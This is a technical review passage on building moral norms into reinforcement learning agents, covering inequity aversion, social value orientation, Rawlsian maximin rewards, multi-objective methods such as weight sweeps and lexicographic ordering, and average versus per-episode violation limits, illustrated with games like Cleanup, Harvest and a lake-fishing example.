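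When every agent receives the group's total reward, an agent that stands still receives the same reward as the agents that are working, so it may never learn to do anything useful. This is called the lazy-agent problem. Hughes and colleagues add that the group total may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it rely too much on the partners they trained with.

A shared reward can still produce a lot of apples. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues tested a reward similar to the group total, in which each agent's reward includes the average of what the others have recently earned. With five agents, it produced 1,530 apples, the most of any method. But the richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

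Inequity-averse agents with the forward-looking estimate produced about 12 per cent fewer apples than agents with the shared reward, but they split both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Their Nash welfare, which increases with both total output and equality, was 270, compared with 70 for the shared reward. The shared reward would have been the better design if collective return were the only measure.

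### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target ratio. They express the ratio as an angle, where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents:

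$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad\qquad u_i = r_i - w \, \lvert \theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i \rvert$$

The agent earns its task reward minus a penalty for missing its target angle, which represents how rewards should be divided between it and the other agents. A target of 0° means the agent should receive everything, 45° means it should receive as much as the others do on average, and 90° means the others should receive everything. As in Hughes and colleagues' method, the comparison uses smoothed rewards.

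For the agents with 10, 6 and 2 apples, the angles are about 22°, 45° and 76°. The middle agent meets a 45° target even though one neighbour has five times as many apples as the other. Inequity aversion would penalise it for both gaps, but the angle depends on the average of the other agents' apples, where the gaps cancel out. The angles would also be the same if every agent had half as many apples, so only the task reward favours a larger harvest.

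McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. In uniform populations every agent had the same target, while in mixed ones the targets varied, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°.

| Population | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
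|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists produced plenty but had very unequal returns. Each agent was rewarded for what the others consumed, so some agents had to consume. Most kept working for the group while a few specialised in consuming what it produced. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem, because the agents settled into fixed roles instead of learning both to harvest and to look after the resource.

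Mixed populations with an average of 75° largely avoided this. In Cleanup they had the highest return and equality of any population tested. Within one mixed population per game, the agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also cleaned more of the river, and set off to clean it while apples were still in view.

It is less clear that diversity itself was responsible. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations may have done better because their average target was less extreme than 90°. They tested both uniform and mixed populations only at an average of 45°, where mixing raised the return in Harvest by less than the variation between runs and both kinds of population failed in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median return in Harvest when the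 average was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the target with a plain weighted sum:

$$\hat r_i = r_i \cos\theta + \bar r_{-i} \sin\theta$$

For angles between 0° and 90°, this amounts to giving the other agents' average reward a weight of w = tan θ. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does once w exceeds 2/3, or about 34°. The agents had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, so with these payoffs the first two should defect and the last two should cooperate. In training, they learned clearly different policies, whereas four selfish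 agents all learned much the same one.

Madhushani and colleagues then trained a selfish newcomer against this mixed group. In a Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Volunteer's Dilemma (Chicken), it did the reverse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected, because no agent in the group responded to its behavior. It would have had a reason to cooperate only if some of them had retaliated. When tested with unfamiliar partners, agents trained against the mixed group scored slightly higher than those trained against selfish agents in the Stag Hunt (0.876 versus 0.856), but lower in the other two games.

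### Concern for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls argued that when goods are unequally distributed, the people who benefit least should have priority. The resulting rule, maximin, ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built this rule into agents they call RAWL·E.

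After each action, a RAWL·E agent checks whether the well-being of the worst-off agent has changed. It adds 0.4 to its task reward if that well-being rose, subtracts 0.4 if it fell, and adds nothing if it stayed the same. The size of the change does not affect the bonus or penalty. The agent learns from the combined reward using a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table.

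Woodgate and colleagues describe the penalty in two ways. In their formula, an agent receives the penalty when the minimum falls, but in their account of the experiment, it receives the penalty when it could have raised the minimum and did not. The second version is much more demanding because it requires the agent to help, not just to avoid making things worse.

Four agents forage for berries on a grid. Each can eat a berry or throw it to another agent. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents can see only the berries in trees, and short agents can see only those on the ground. In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. An agent's well-being is the number of days it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

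The baseline agents, which used the same learning algorithm without the Rawlsian bonus, earned 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. To avoid giving RAWL·E agents more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues cut the RAWL·E reward for eating to 0.8 and left the reward for throwing at 0.5. With the bonus, a throw that helps the worst-off agent earns a RAWL·E agent 0.9, more than eating the berry.

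The full version of *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) gives these averages over 2,000 test episodes. It measures inequality with the Gini index, so lower is better.

| Measure | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Inequality of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
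| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Fewest berries eaten | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Episode length (maximum 50) | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

The clearest gain was in the well-being of the worst-off agent, which the rule is meant to protect. It rose by about half in the allotments and by about a third in the capabilities harvest. Inequality fell in both, and total well-being did not fall. Agents ate more berries in total, and the agent that ate least also ate more, but neither increase was statistically significant. RAWL·E groups survived slightly longer, but Woodgate and colleagues call the difference negligible.

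They also recorded norms, defined as if-then rules shared by at least 90 per cent of the agents. One norm was to throw a berry if the agent is healthy, has a moderate supply and has a neighbour who is doing badly. RAWL·E agents used cooperative norms like this about 60 per cent more often than the baseline in the allotments and about 80 per cent more often in the capabilities harvest.

Part of the difference may come from the adjusted rewards. Throwing was worth half as much as eating for the baseline agents but 62.5 per cent as much for RAWL·E agents, before the bonus. The penalties for failed throws were also smaller. A control group with the adjusted rewards and no bonus would have separated the effect of the adjustments from that of the bonus. The published settings don't fit the episode lengths. Agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so no agent should have starved within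 50 steps, yet many episodes ended early.

A new berry appears whenever an agent eats one, so agents cannot cause a lasting collapse by overharvesting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about conserving a shared resource. Robustness here means how long the agents survive, and their problem is how to distribute the food.

### Learning the incentive from ranked outcomes

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) infer a reward from examples of what happened to the group, rather than starting from a formula for fairness as inequity aversion, social value orientation and maximin do. Their goal is resilience, meaning that the group keeps functioning and recovers after a shock.

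They first recorded 500 runs of a simplified Harvest game in which two agents acted at random. Halfway through each run, some apples disappeared. They scored each run on how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequally the agents ate and how long they went without food. Each score compared the disrupted run with an undisrupted one, both as conditions worsened and as they recovered.

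The researchers measure each objective separately, then rank runs by the harmonic mean of the scores, which gives heavy weight to one bad result. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

An algorithm then searches for a reward function that gives higher-ranked runs a higher total. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The recorded runs don't have to be good, because the algorithm uses only their ranking. The best version used six features chosen by the researchers, including the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple and the density of apples around it. Versions that learned directly from the full state of the game did worse, possibly because 500 runs were too few.

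The learned reward did not work well alone. Some agents trained on it preserved the apples by eating very few, which scored well on resilience but defeated the purpose of harvesting. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore added each agent's own consumption back into the reward, which is another case of reward embedding.

They tested this hybrid reward on runs of 5,000 steps with three kinds of disruption: lost apples, slower regrowth and a period in which one agent moved at random. Agents trained with it ate the last remaining apple in 13.2 per cent of runs, much less often than agents trained by standard methods, and ate more in total.

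In a larger game with four agents and three trees, the pattern was similar:

| Agents | Apples eaten | Steps survived (maximum 2,000) | Runs in which agents ate the last apple | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 | 0.889 |
| Own consumption only | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 | 0.814 |
| Random | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 | 0.274 |

The hybrid reward clearly helped the apples last, although its advantage in resilience over the selfish reward was not statistically significant in the larger game. The comparison did not include inequity aversion or social value orientation, so it does not show whether learning the reward works better than writing one by hand. The designer also still has to choose the measures of a good outcome and, in the best version, the features of the reward.

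### Seeing and comparing other agents' rewards

Outside a simulation, agents can rarely observe each other's rewards. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent everyone's smoothed rewards, RAWL·E agents see everyone's well-being, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues assume that the whole state of the game is visible and that the time of the disruption is known.

Mohamed and colleagues remove the need to observe other agents' rewards by having each agent learn a model of its own rewards. During training, each agent observes what another agent saw and did, and estimates what it would have earned in that agent's place. In Cleanup, agents using these estimates collected about as many apples as agents with access to the true rewards. In Harvest, agents with the true rewards collected more, although most of the extra apples went to one agent.

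The method is sensitive to how much of the map agents can see. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to 15 by 15 cells, inequity aversion collapsed because the forward-looking estimate became misleading. A second version, which leaves the task reward unchanged and includes other agents' outcomes only when updating the policy, was less affected. It worked for agents that simply value others' gains, but not for inequity aversion.

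Even agents that can see one another's rewards need a common scale to compare them. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner three, so a rule that compares prison terms would treat the betrayer as the victim.

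Demir and colleagues found the same mistake in Harvest when five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under social value orientation, they used their beams to knock high earners out of the game, since this narrowed the gap. The researchers address this by rescaling each agent's smoothed reward to run from 0, at the lowest value the agent has reached so far, to 1, at the highest.

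They also gave agents with more influence a heavier moral weight, and replaced global information with estimates that agents pass on when they meet. Together, these changes removed the targeted attacks and led to more cooperation. With rescaling, however, an agent that others have always kept away from the apples can appear to be doing well, because it is measured against its own low maximum.

### Protection from free-riders

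Agents whose rewards depend on others' earnings can also be exploited by agents that do not share the norm. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when most of the group had it. Envy gives an agent a reason to punish free-riders, but the fines can do more harm than the free-riding.

Another weakness of the maximin reward is that it ignores why an agent is badly off. A neighbour that never forages would soon become the worst-off in the group, and RAWL·E agents would earn a bonus for feeding it. Woodgate and colleagues tested only groups in which every agent followed the same rule, so they did not measure how much food such a neighbour could take.

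## Keeping objectives separate

Unlike inequity aversion, social value orientation and the maximin bonus, MORL algorithms keep the task and norm objectives separate until the agent chooses an action or training ends.

The simplest MORL agent is a modified Q-learner. In the version Hayes and colleagues describe, the agent stores a vector of estimates for each state and action, with one entry per objective, and uses the scalarisation function to decide which action is best.

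1. The agent looks up the vector for each available action, such as (expected catch, expected stock left).
2. It applies the trade-off rule to these vectors and takes the top-ranked action, apart from occasional random exploration.
3. It receives a vector of rewards and observes the new state s′.
4. It applies the rule again to find the best next action, a*, and updates every entry of its estimate using that action:

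$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(s,a) + \alpha \bigl( \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a) \bigr)$$

All the entries have to use the same a*. If each objective used its own best next action, the catch estimate would be based on the agent fishing as hard as it can and the stock estimate on it not fishing at all, and no policy could achieve both estimates.

This procedure produces one policy, for a trade-off that the designer fixed in advance. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe two situations where fixing it in advance is impossible. A transport operator may have to buy pollution credits whose price changes daily, or a committee may be unable to put a number on a view that a new railway would spoil. In both cases the algorithm can learn a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every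 trade-off that might apply. The operator then picks the policy that matches the day's price, while the committee compares real alternatives, which Roijers and colleagues consider much easier than weighing hypothetical ones.

### Three ways to fish a lake

Suppose an agent fishes a lake one season at a time, and a hatchery restocks the lake between seasons so that each season is independent of the last. The agent has three policies.

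| Policy | Catch | Stock left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

The catch is the task reward and the stock left is the moral reward. No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Now give the catch a weight of w and the stock a weight of 1 − w. The policies score

$$A: 10w \qquad B: 4w + 4(1-w) = 4 \qquad C: 10(1-w)$$

At w = 0.5, A and C both score 5, and at any other weight one of them scores more. B always scores 4, so no weighted sum ranks it first. Measuring the catch in kilograms instead of tons would not change this, because it only changes the weights.

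The convex hull consists of the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights, here A and C. On a graph of catch against stock, B lies below the straight line from A to C. Someone might still prefer B. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can dig at a site rich in one mineral, a site rich in another, or a poorer site with some of each. An owner with customers for both minerals may want the mixed site even though no pair of prices makes it the most valuable.

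A rule such as "leave at least 4, then catch as much as possible" does select B if the agent must use the same policy every season. The minimum excludes A, which leaves nothing, and B catches more than C. The maximin rule, which ranks policies by the lower of their two scores, also selects B.

### Sweeping the weights

A weight sweep finds the convex hull by trying many trade-offs. For each weight in a list, such as w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the designer merges the rewards, trains an ordinary single-objective agent, and records its policy's catch and stock. At the lake, the five runs below w = 0.5 produce C, the five above it produce A, and the run at 0.5 could produce either. Eleven training runs therefore yield two policies. Each run merges the objectives, but the records list catch and stock separately, and someone chooses a policy from those records at deployment.

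Adaptive searches need fewer runs. Training at w = 1 and w = 0 gives A and C, which tie at w = 0.5. One more run at 0.5 can then show whether another policy ever beats both. Each policy's score is linear in w, so if no policy scores above 5 at the tie, none beats both A and C at any other weight.

Other methods learn the whole set in one training process. Pareto Q-learning stores several vectors for each state and action and deletes the dominated ones, so it can keep B. According to Hayes and colleagues, such methods mostly work only with tables, which limits them to small environments. For larger ones, researchers often train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, and vary the weights at random during training. The user can then enter any weights at deployment. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*,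 point out that some papers on these networks describe their results as Pareto sets even though the method can only find the convex hull. The convex hull leaves out B, so a user choosing from these results would never see it.

### Ranking the objectives

With a weighted sum, a large enough catch can make up for any loss of stock. Lexicographic ordering rules this out by ranking the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm in which the agent has a separate Q-function for each objective. To choose an action, the agent first keeps the available actions whose value on the first objective is within a small tolerance τ of the best. From these it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the second objective, and so on down the list. It then picks at random from those that remain.

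Learning uses the same filter. If $\mathcal{A}_i(s')$ is the set of actions that survive all the objectives ranked above objective i, the update is

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(s,a) + \alpha \Bigl( r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_i(s')} Q_i(s',a') \Bigr)$$

The catch estimate therefore assumes that the agent will go on respecting the stock.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the environment is finite, the agent keeps trying every action, and a few standard conditions hold. The tolerance τ must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, which the designer generally can't know beforehand. For larger tolerances, they prove that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a tolerance of 1 could therefore reduce the return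 on that objective by up to 100 points.

At the lake, ranking stock first selects C and ranking catch first selects A, so a strict ranking is no better than a weighted sum at reaching the compromise, B. Any weight on stock above 0.5 also selects C, which illustrates the result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a large enough moral weight can reproduce a lexicographic choice. Setting τ to 6 would keep B, whose stock of 4 is within 6 of the best. But the same tolerance on catch would also keep C, since its catch of 0 is within 6 of B's 4, and the agent would pick between them at random. The agent is certain to choose B only if the designer sets a separate tolerance below 4 for catch. A tolerance of 6 on stock also exceeds the smallest difference in stock between two policies, which is 4, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

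Skalse and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts the policy directly. It improves each objective without noticeably reducing the more important ones, and it handles them all at once by learning at different speeds. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that the algorithm keeps adjusting, so the objectives are merged at every training step even though the designer states them separately.

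### Setting a threshold

Thresholded lexicographic ordering ignores any improvement beyond a level that the designer considers good enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines it as capping the value of every objective except the last at a threshold, then comparing policies on each objective in order of priority. If the threshold on stock is 4, A, B and C score 0, 4 and 4. B and C tie, so the rule selects B for its larger catch. If no policy could leave a stock of 4, the rule would select the one that left the most.

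The original form of thresholded Q-learning applies the same cap within the update, where $\tau_i$ is now the threshold for objective i:

$$\hat Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl( \tau_i,\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[ r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_i(s')} \hat Q_i(s',a') \bigr] \Bigr)$$

An action passes the filter if its value reaches the threshold. A later variant learns uncapped values and accepts any action whose value is within a set distance, called the slack, of the best. A threshold suits a goal such as "arrive within 30 minutes", while slack suits one such as "take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest route".

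Thresholds are easy to state, but agents can have trouble learning with them. Tercan and Prabhu show this with a small maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The only reward for the first objective comes at the goal. Discounting makes actions further from the goal worth less than that reward, so they fall below the threshold. The agent then focuses on reaching the goal and walks over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could always reach the goal later, so it may never go there.

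An earlier study had found another failure, in tasks where the agent earns the thresholded reward along the way. Q-values count only future rewards, so an agent that needs 4 points and already has 3 still looks for actions expected to earn 4 more, when 1 would be enough.

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly. It tries to improve the most important objective still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each update to avoid harming the objectives ranked above it. In a maze with rewards along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes. In a maze where the first objective was rewarded only at the goal, 4 of 10 did. Thresholded Q-learning failed in both settings, so this is an improvement. However, a designer relying on the method to enforce a norm would still have to test every trained agent.

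### Good on average or good every season

Suppose that instead of using the same policy every season, the agent plays A in 60 per cent of seasons and C in the other 40 per cent. Its average catch is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the average stock left is 0.4 × 10 = 4. On average, this mixture leaves as much stock as B and catches 50 per cent more, but it empties the lake in the 60 per cent of seasons when it plays A.

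Whether the mixture satisfies the norm depends on when the rule applies. If u is the trade-off rule and **G** is the vector of returns from one episode, here one season, the two criteria are

$$\text{SER} = u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr]$$

SER (scalarised expected returns) averages the returns across episodes and then applies the rule, while ESR (expected scalarised returns) applies the rule to each episode and then averages the results. Let u equal the catch if at least 4 is left, and −1 otherwise.

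| Policy | Average (catch, stock) | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every season | (10, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| B every season | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C every season | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| A in 60%, C in 40% | (6, 4) | 6 | −0.6 |

The mixture is the best policy under SER, but under ESR it is worse than catching nothing. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always rank policies the same way, so the choice between them matters only for non-linear rules.

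Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice between SER and ESR with a commuter. SER fits if the employer is flexible, because early days can make up for late ones, while ESR fits if the employer fines every late arrival. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company that serves one client on some days and another on the rest. The split is fair on average, but each day one client gets nothing and may cancel the contract. In the fishing example, SER is reasonable only because the hatchery restocks the lake; otherwise, the first season of A would end the fishery.

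If random choices are acceptable and only averages matter, B is no longer on the Pareto front, because the mixture dominates it. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states the general result that the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same once random policies are allowed. After a weight sweep finds A and C, the designer then only has to choose the proportions in which to mix them. Missing B still matters when the agent must follow one fixed policy, or when the norm must hold every season.

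However, the designer cannot choose those proportions using the weighted reward alone. At w = 0.5, every mixture of A and C scores 5, and at any other weight one of the pure policies is best. To arrive at 60/40, the designer still needs the rule about leaving 4.

The agent can also beat B on average without acting at random, by alternating between A and C, which averages (5, 5). Roijers and colleagues give a similar case with discounting, in which three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

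A policy can also be unacceptable because it is random. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Similarly, a town below a dam would object to any chance of the operator draining the reservoir, however good the average outcome.

### Why non-linear rules need memory

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the immediate reward and the value of later rewards. A non-linear rule for combining objectives does not split this way. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the score is the lower of two totals, and the agent must choose between adding (4, 4) and adding (0, 5). The better choice depends on the totals the agent has already accumulated.

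| Totals so far | Score after adding (4, 4) | Score after adding (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 7 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 4 | 5 |

The best action in a given environment state can differ depending on what the agent has already collected. When it does, an agent whose policy depends only on that state will get one of the cases wrong. The usual convergence proofs fail for the same reason.

Under ESR, the designer can fix this by adding the running totals to the state and giving a single reward at the end of the episode, calculated by applying the rule to the final totals. This turns the task back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The state keeps the objectives separate throughout the episode, and the final reward combines them.

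The drawback is that tracking the total adds many states. If an agent catches a whole number of tons from 0 to 20 each month, its total after a year can take 241 values, and a Q-table that tracks this total may need up to 241 times as many rows. A reward that arrives only at the end also makes it harder to learn which months mattered. Another option is to avoid the Bellman equation by searching over policies directly and scoring complete episodes.

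Under SER, an agent needs more than memory of the current episode if the environment is random. Suppose some seasons are stormy and others calm. How much the agent should catch in a stormy season depends on what it would do in a calm one, because the rule applies to the average of both. Hayes and colleagues cite work showing that such an agent cannot choose well from the information in its current state alone.

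### What a single reward can express

No weighted sum of catch and stock selects B, but other single rewards do. For example, a designer who wants B every season could reward the agent with the ESR scores from the table above, which are 4 for B, 0 for C and −1 for A. An ordinary Q-learner would then learn to choose B.

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that for any policy that always chooses the same action in a given state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. This result has limited practical use, because a designer who could write such a reward would already need to know what the agent should do in every state.

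Agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too. For rules that apply to average returns, they prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the full ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Lexicographic ordering, maximin and "reach a threshold, then maximise" all fail the test, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

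In the lake example, the 60/40 mixture scores 6 under SER, more than either A (−1) or C (0). A single reward cannot reproduce this ranking, because the value of a mixture would be the weighted average of its parts' values and could never exceed the better one. The theorem is compatible with the large-weight result of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which concerns only the optimal policies and not how the others rank.

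Some norms cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, even without averages. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They prove that each definition allows some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Some norms can't be captured by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent visits North Lake and then South Lake, and either fishes each lake or lets it rest. The norm is to fish exactly one of them. If the reward depends only on the current lake and action, a policy's value is the sum of a value for North Lake and a value for South Lake. Together, the two acceptable policies fish each lake once and rest each lake once. So do the two unacceptable policies, fishing both lakes and resting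 both. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. They can if the agent remembers what it did at North Lake and the reward depends on that memory.

Abel and colleagues also provide polynomial-time algorithms that take a finite environment and a task, and either construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists. In a small, fully known environment, a designer could use them to check whether a reward can express a norm before training an agent.

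*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows, as restated in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat delay. A strict lexicographic ordering violates continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of a bad outcome can be worth taking for a gain. The SER score of the 60/40 mixture violates independence, which implies that a lottery is never better than its best prize.

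Abel and Ho treat each kind of reward as a language for stating preferences, so a designer can ask what it can express. They point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that keep a running total of a relevant quantity. These agents can pursue goals like keeping that total within a range, which is closer to a catch quota than a bonus per ton is.

### Is one reward enough?

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising reward, expressed as a single number, is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. Their best argument is that a single number can already represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, so an agent that can maximise any such reward needs no special method for each case. They also argued that even a simple reward can require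 complex behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector rewards are the more general case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. They pointed out that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front and that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as lexicographic ones. They also saw the pebble collector as a warning, since an agent that pursues one quantity without limit has no reason to spare anything else.

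The argument about expressive power is weaker than it first appears, because a single reward can produce B and, with enough memory, can express any rule that applies to whole episodes. A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* similarly objected that an agent that calculates a vector and then scalarises it is still maximising a single objective, though a more complicated one.

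The same reader named two advantages that hold despite this objection. People can inspect the vector and change the trade-off while the agent is running. Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is similar. Designers are unlikely to get the trade-off right the first time, and priorities change. An agent that has learned a set of policies can switch to another without retraining. An agent trained on the merged reward also has no record of how its score divides between task and norm. After an accident, investigators can use the separate scores to ask whether the agent misjudged the consequences or followed a bad trade-off.

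Silver and colleagues asked what could give rise to intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues largely asked what people should build. The second question matters more to a designer who wants an agent to follow a moral norm. Its answer depends on whether anyone will need to check or revise the trade-off between objectives after training. If the trade-off is certain and permanent, combining the objectives into a single reward loses little.

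### What separation costs

Keeping objectives separate takes more computation, which grows quickly with the number of objectives. Sweeping the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and would take 92,378 for ten. In their 2024 review, Vamplew and colleagues note that most research uses two to four objectives and that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of them. They mention ten because one influential psychological theory identifies ten human values. Adaptive searches and weight-conditioned networks reduce the computation, but they target the convex hull and so miss policies like B.

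MORL still requires someone to decide how much each objective matters. Smith and colleagues regard some relative scale between objectives as unavoidable, and warn that a badly calibrated objective can dominate the others. Setting a threshold also requires this kind of judgement, since someone has to decide that 4 is enough stock and 3 is not. In a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, they found that an agent learned faster with a smooth rule that penalises losses heavily than with a threshold. They also note that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious rule might never act, because every action harms something.

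A coverage set also leaves the final choice open. At the lake, A and C are both correct outputs, and the algorithm favours neither. If fishers want A and conservationists want C, they still have to negotiate, vote or appoint someone to decide, unless the system learns the trade-off from their judgements.

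## Limits on average and limits in every episode

A designer who limits an agent's violations must again choose between SER and ESR, since the limit can apply to the average over many episodes or to each one. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), an agent does no harm in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 units of harm in each of the other 10. Its average of 10 units per episode is well within a limit of 25, but in one episode out of ten it does four times the harm that limit allows.

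*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares the two kinds of limit in Craftax, a survival game introduced in *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). A single agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights and looks for food. The game's own score is the task reward. Singh and colleagues added three dilemmas and trained agents on each separately.

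| Dilemma | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| No Killing | Killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, for food (the agent can grow plants instead) |
| Sustainability | Each unit of wood taken beyond 8 in an episode |
| Proportional Force | Killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away |

The moral reward is −10 for any step with a violation. The first training method, reward embedding, adds it to the task reward. In one version the episode ends at the first violation, in another it ends at the fourth, and in the last it continues regardless. The second method tries five moral weights from 0.1 to 10. The other two methods set an explicit limit.

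### A price that adjusts to the limit

The Lagrangian method maximises the average task return while keeping the average number of violations per episode at or below a limit d. The agent learns from a weighted sum in which the weight, λ, changes during training. If c is the number of violations at a step and Ĉ is the recent average per episode, then

$$\tilde r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)$$

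where η sets the speed of adjustment and λ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. With a limit of 0.5, a recent average of 2 and η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.15. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises when the agent is over the limit and can fall when it is safely under.

The designer states the limit on violations separately, but training combines the objectives at every step. The penalty for each violation also depends only on the average number of violations per episode, so an agent that commits one violation in every episode would face the same penalty as an agent that commits ten in every tenth episode and none in the others.

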